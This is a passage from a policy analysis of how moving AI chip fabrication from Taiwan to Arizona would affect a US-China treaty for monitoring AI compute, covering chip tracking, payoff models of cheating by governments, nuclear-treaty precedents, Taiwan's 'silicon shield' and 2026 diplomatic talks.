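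Moving chipmaking to the United States would have a limited effect on which state can order on-chip mechanisms, because American companies design most AI accelerators. Congress can require Nvidia to put a meter in its chips whether TSMC makes them in Taiwan or Arizona. If the fabs were in the United States, Congress could also bar them from making foreign companies' chips that lack a meter. Neither power would cover chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, so China would have to pass its own law requiring meters in those.

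As long as dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, inspectors could lose track of them on each trip. The draft treaty would require both governments to coordinate every shipment with the monitoring body.

A box of 25 wafers holds about 1,200 good dies, enough for 75 clusters at the draft treaty's threshold. A plant that exported 20,000 wafers a month would ship 800 boxes in that time. A thief could do little with bare dies without memory and a packaging plant, but a state may have both, and Huawei managed to use the Sophgo dies. The risk should shrink once packaging plants open in Arizona.

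The draft treaty would also affect the relocation of chipmaking. It would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of its executive council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so ASML would need China's consent to send a machine to Arizona once the treaty took effect. A government that expected such a treaty would have a reason to equip its fabs before then.

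### Chips already sold

Moving fabs does not affect the chips that companies have already bought. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has identified the data centres for only 15%. Of the 4.5 million not traced to owners, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

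A million chips is about what the plant in the example would produce in one month if it made only single-die AI processors. A million H100s gathered in one place by one owner would reach even the loosest limit, 10²⁷ operations, in 12 days. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, and some may be slower than an H100. But the estimate shows that counting new wafers perfectly would not be enough.

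Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Barnett warns that a government expecting a treaty might also stockpile chips before it took effect.

Old, unmonitored AI chips could remain dangerous for the few years they last, even though new chips will soon far outnumber them. According to the draft treaty's commentary, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. An old chip would not necessarily become less dangerous with age, either. If the operations needed to train a given model keep falling to a third each year, a hidden chip that still works after three years could do as much towards training that model as 27 such chips could at the start. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient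 training as well as the chips.

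## Whether relocation makes a monitoring agreement more or less likely

An agreement is feasible if inspectors could detect cheating, but states also have to be willing to join and stay. Relocation affects feasibility slightly, because it adds sites and border crossings for inspectors to watch. It could affect willingness more, because it changes what each government would gain or give up by signing.

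For now, agreeing to monitoring mostly means letting in foreign inspectors, because the electronic checks that could replace them are not ready. Governments may refuse, but Barnett considers refusal reversible, unlike progress in training methods.

### How plants in Arizona could help

A monitoring agreement needs the consent of every state that hosts an essential stage of chip production. The United States would have to join anyway, so when a plant moves there from Taiwan, no third government can keep it out of the agreement. Taiwan is the hardest host to include because Beijing claims the island and objects when other states sign treaties with it.

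Taiwan expects to keep far more leading-edge capacity than the United States even in 2036, so until then relocation would reduce, but not eliminate, the damage if Taiwan refused to join a monitoring agreement.

The United States could also pass a law requiring its chip plants to admit international inspectors, as it did for chemical companies in a 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. But that act lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Chinese negotiators would expect the United States to want similar exceptions for chip plants. Taiwan could insist on exceptions too, but China could refuse to sign an agreement with the United States until Congress removed the American ones.

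Relocation would also make the American chip supply less vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a Chinese invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. A government that fears losing its supply has a reason to stockpile chips and reject limits on using them. A secure supply might make limits easier to accept, but it could also make a government think it doesn't need an agreement.

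### How they could hurt

If chipmaking moved to the United States, the same government would compete with China in AI, decide who may buy the chips, and control inspectors' access to the plants. Taiwan is not neutral either, since it depends on American weapons and TSMC quickly obeyed Washington's 2024 order to stop serving some Chinese customers. But Washington could falsify a chip count in Arizona on its own, while a false count in Taiwan would probably also require the Taiwanese government to stay silent.

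China would also have to consider that the United States might leave the agreement. The commentary on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises the concern that a country could join, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw, because its plants could go on producing chips for years. It does not name the United States, but Beijing could see the Arizona fabs as this kind of risk. Independent records of memory and blank-wafer sales would help check the American count, but they would not stop Washington from withdrawing.

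Taiwan and South Korea would lose some of their leverage if chipmaking relocates, though South Korea would lose little while it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A host with fewer chip sales at risk might consent to monitoring more readily, but it would also have less reason to spend money on policing the agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips able to prove how their owners use them could let smaller states trust promises from stronger ones. It also acknowledges that a global system for controlling compute could be seriously abused.

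A state that can act alone has less need of a treaty. With enough fabs at home, Washington could deny chips to a rival without asking Taiwan. It still could not stop SMIC or see inside SMIC's plants, so a treaty would still be useful. But Trump's reluctance to add guardrails does not depend on where the fabs are. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was already reluctant in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

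### When each side would sign

A small example shows how these effects combine. The numbers are illustrative and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose the United States and China are considering limits on AI training, and a third state, the host, makes all the advanced chips. Each power scores 0 if the two race without an agreement. If both keep an agreement, each gains 8 points from the lower risk, after the cost of its own inspections. The host loses 2 points from lost sales and inspections, so each power pays it 1 point to take part. Each power ends with 7 points and the host with 0.

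A power that cheats without being caught in time gets 20 points, and the other loses 30. If it is caught, the agreement collapses and both return to the race. If the chance of escaping detection is *u*, cheating is worth 20 × *u* points on average. Each power therefore complies if 20 × *u* is at most 7, so *u* can be at most 35%. If inspections leave a 20% chance of escape, both powers sign.

Now suppose that the United States hosts all the plants. It bears the host's burden and China still loses 1 point, so each again gets 7 points if both keep the agreement. But without an agreement, the United States can withhold chips. Suppose this makes the race worth 5 points to the United States and −5 to China.

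If the chance of escaping detection is still 20%, cheating is worth 8 points to the United States (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5), more than the 7 it gets from complying. China can foresee this, so it refuses to sign. The chance has to fall to about 13% before the United States prefers to comply. China, by contrast, would comply even with a 48% chance of escaping detection, because being caught would return it to a race without American-made chips.

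| | Third state hosts all plants | United States hosts a small share | United States hosts all plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the race to the US and China | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 5 and −5 |
| Value of a kept agreement to each | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Highest chance of escape at which the US complies | 35% | 32% | 13% |
| Highest chance of escape at which China complies | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Governments that must sign | 3 | 3 | 2 |

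The middle column is closest to what current construction plans would produce. Inspections would need to be only slightly better than before, but Taiwan would still have to sign. Full relocation would remove Taiwan's veto but require much stricter inspection of American plants. If the ability to withhold chips were worth more than 7 points, the United States would not sign.

The result depends heavily on the 20 points assigned to successful cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state would break an agreement only if it thought its rival was doing so. On that view, secretly building superintelligence is too dangerous to be worth much. If successful cheating were worth 4 points instead of 20, both powers would keep the agreement in all three cases, even with weak inspections. Relocation therefore matters most to governments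 that think they could win a race safely.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem over time. An agreement can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, cooperation ends after about 19 months because compute keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater can catch up faster. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents cooperation from the start. If China demanded more inspections because the plants were American, relocation could therefore shorten an agreement or rule it out.

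But Gan finds that deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If relocation helped Washington keep China short of chips, deterring Chinese cheating could take less monitoring. These durations rest on assumed values for the two countries, so they are better evidence of how the problem works than of how long a real agreement would last.

### What nuclear agreements suggest

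#### Voluntary inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to accept IAEA inspections, except for the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons. All five have voluntarily offered to open some civil plants to inspection. President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer in 1967, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

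The United States lets the IAEA inspect some of its nuclear plants, which is encouraging for a chip agreement because it shows that a powerful state may admit inspectors to make a bargain look fair. But the United States chooses which plants are eligible and can remove them from the list, and the IAEA has inspected only a small fraction of them. These inspections are a small burden on the host because they are not meant to stop it from making weapons, whereas inspections of chip plants in Arizona would have to be able to catch the United States cheating.

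The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Barnett notes that the two governments accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under START despite deep mistrust. Each side had something to limit and sites to open, as the United States and China would under a chip agreement. But chips, unlike nuclear missiles, are commercial products sold to many customers.

#### A group of suppliers

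India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

The group shows that rivals can cooperate to keep a technology from others. An agreement to keep AI chips from terrorists or small states might work the same way. Quartz (2026) reports that Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in May that AI talks would try to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups. It is harder for the two largest users to agree to limit themselves.

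Common export rules are also weak against a member that changes its mind, a point Scher and Thiergart make about shared controls on AI chips. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from one of its main rules. A country that hosts most of the world's chip plants could press for similar exceptions for its partners.

#### A jointly owned plant

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to cooperate on its technology. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest. The three governments supervise the technology together, so none of them can transfer it alone.

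Urenco also has a plant in New Mexico, much as TSMC has one in Arizona. The United States hosts and regulates the Urenco plant, but the European partners keep the centrifuge designs secret from it. A government can therefore host an advanced plant without controlling the technology inside. But Urenco's founders were allies, so the company is weak evidence that rivals could share a fab. Joint control also did not prevent A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs and taking them to Pakistan in the 1970s.

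#### Where the comparison fails

Enriching uranium to weapons grade leaves traces that inspectors can detect, but a fab makes the same chip for a lawful buyer as for a secret data centre. The IAEA also treats a fixed amount of material, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, while the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

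### Taiwan's silicon shield

The host in the payoff example asks only for compensation, but Taiwan may think its fabs protect it from attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase for this idea, the "silicon shield", in a 2001 book. China might hold back to avoid losing its supply of chips, and the United States might defend Taiwan for the same reason.

Pollard and Brown cite estimates that a Chinese blockade would cost the world economy $2.7 trillion and an all-out war $10 trillion. Losses that large would give governments a reason to avoid a war, but the estimates are not evidence that chips have prevented one.

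There are several reasons to doubt that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from China. China did not invade Taiwan before TSMC existed, so its restraint since then may have other causes. It has also held larger military exercises around the island as TSMC's lead has grown. US export controls have given China less to lose from a war, since it can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips. American support for Taiwan also predates the island's dominance in chipmaking. When China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996, Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups, even though Intel was then making the leading processors mostly at its own plants.

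The evidence suggests that chips make a war over Taiwan more damaging and give the United States another reason to care about the island, but they are unlikely to be the main reason Taiwan has not been invaded.

#### Taiwanese views of Arizona

Taiwan's government presents TSMC's American plants as an expansion of the industry rather than a transfer, and it keeps the newest processes at home. In 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need, arguing that the United States could better defend Taiwan if it made more of its own chips. Cheng rejected the proposal. Opposition politicians in Taiwan have accused the government of giving away the island's most valuable industry.

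China's Taiwan Affairs Office has made a similar accusation, that Washington is trying to hollow out Taiwan's competitive industries (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*). The office has an interest in turning Taiwanese voters against their government, so its statement is weak evidence of what Beijing really fears. But it suggests that China would present an agreement built around Arizona as another way for Washington to take Taiwan's industry.

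At the planned pace, the Arizona plants should weaken the shield only slowly. Taiwan's leaders may still refuse an agreement that would encourage companies to leave faster. Money would not compensate them if they thought the agreement made an invasion more likely.

#### What a war would do

Barnett expects that a war between the United States and China would prevent even basic diplomacy, let alone a verification agreement. Each side would also have more reason to build advanced AI in the hope of a military advantage. If an agreement were already in force, inspectors would have to leave Taiwan, and neither power could be sure where the last chips made there had gone.

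*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an invasion of Taiwan could give China a decisive advantage in AI. China would probably need years to gain that advantage, because Huawei makes only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia and the United States has far more AI chips in use than China. After the Taiwanese fabs stopped, the American lead would shrink gradually as those chips wore out and Huawei expanded.

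Relocation therefore offers the most protection against a long interruption, but only once US packaging plants open. It would do little to save an agreement in a war, because the agreement would fail for political reasons even if Arizona kept producing chips.

### US-China and multilateral talks in late 2026

The United States and China now have a regular dialogue on AI, but they have not announced any plan to count chips or inspect plants. They held one official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for two years.

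| Meeting in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | They set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | They agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI |
| Miami, mid-December | The two leaders are due to meet at the G20 summit |

The September terms come from a White House fact sheet described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

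In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Sharing them could help an agreement based on safety tests, but it would not show how many chips either country has.

Trump and Xi also disagree about regulating AI. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is not evidence that China would admit inspectors. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement on military AI as separate from competition over AI and said American labs had to keep their lead.

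The incident channel could still be a useful start. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. AI is developing much faster than missiles did, so a similar delay would probably make a chip agreement useless.

#### Who should run the talks

Trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the AI talks, according to a Reuters report cited in a May analysis from Fudan University. The dialogue will probably focus partly on export controls, according to the same analysis. This could help a chip agreement, since tariffs, chip sales and inspections would be negotiated together, but it could also make inspections look like another trade demand.

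*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the US-China dialogue and starting with a modest exchange on technical risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, instead of an arms-control deal. This would be easier to start, but a chip agreement could hardly avoid export controls, because China would probably want better access to chips in return for letting inspectors count the chips it already has.

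Officials would also have to turn any promise into a working system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can create a channel but need capable agencies to evaluate models, agree on thresholds and follow up. Xiao (2026), writing from a Chinese university in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also favours practical cooperation alongside competition. Quartz reports that China wanted technical rather than political talks.

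#### Talks among more countries

Wider talks have not produced a monitoring agreement either. The United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies around the time of a G20 meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see the two countries moving apart. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

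These partnerships could complicate an agreement built by the United States and China. Barnett expects such an agreement to be easier if each country can bring in its allies. If more countries develop advanced AI or refuse to align with either power, negotiators will have more governments to satisfy.

### Ways to make American plants easier to trust

Joint inspection could address China's doubts about counts made in Arizona. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each major bloc keep at least one representative at every plant involved in making secure AI hardware. Cameras would monitor the plants, and an international official might have to give permission before machines could make a different design. The proposal mainly concerns small security processors that check what an AI chip is doing, so inspectors might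 not need to see every step in making the AI chip itself.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Like random audits of a chip register, this would work only against large-scale cheating.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the two sides could not agree on one design, each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their results differed. Neither China nor the United States would have to trust the other's processor, but both would still need to trust the enclosure protecting the mechanism that compares the results.

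#### Opening Chinese plants in return

Reciprocal access may be the best argument for relocation. If all the advanced fabs were in Taiwan, the United States would have to ask Taiwan to admit Chinese inspectors before it could offer China access in return for visits to SMIC. Taiwan would almost certainly see the inspectors as a security threat. The United States can offer access to fabs in Arizona without asking Taiwan.

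The exchange would still be uneven. Chinese inspectors could learn how TSMC runs a more advanced process, while American inspectors could learn which foreign machines SMIC depends on and who its customers are. In the early 1980s, countries with uranium centrifuge plants agreed that IAEA inspectors could make short-notice visits to the halls where the machines ran, under rules that protected the designs. Chipmakers could reduce this problem in a similar way, by letting inspectors see wafer boxes and records but not machine settings.

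The United States could begin by opening one Arizona fab to inspectors, as Johnson offered to do with civil nuclear plants. This would test the inspection rules without waiting for a treaty, but China might get information while giving nothing in return. It would be safer to open the fab only for as long as China opened a comparable SMIC plant.

Washington could also use the tariff to prepare for inspections. Commerce has to verify a company's US capacity before granting an offset quota, so it could require the company to keep wafer records in a form that inspectors could later use. Companies would probably resist if they thought the government might share the records with China.

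#### A plant with several owners

An international consortium could go further and own the plants jointly. TSMC already shares ownership of its Dresden plant with three European companies, so joint ownership is compatible with its business. But its partners there are customers in friendly countries. Joint ownership with China would require the United States to let China take part in technology that US export controls are meant to keep from it.

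Shares in a plant would also be of little use without access to its output. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. After the 1979 revolution it did not receive the enriched uranium it expected, and it has since cited Eurodif as a reason to build its own plants. China could expect the same treatment if it held a minority share in an Arizona fab.

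A consortium would be more credible if it had plants in several member countries and each member could withhold something the others needed. That would give up some of the efficiency of making chips in one place, and it would again involve the extra governments that relocation was supposed to remove. Such a consortium is also much less likely than joint inspection in the next few years, since Washington and Beijing have not even agreed to count each other's chips.
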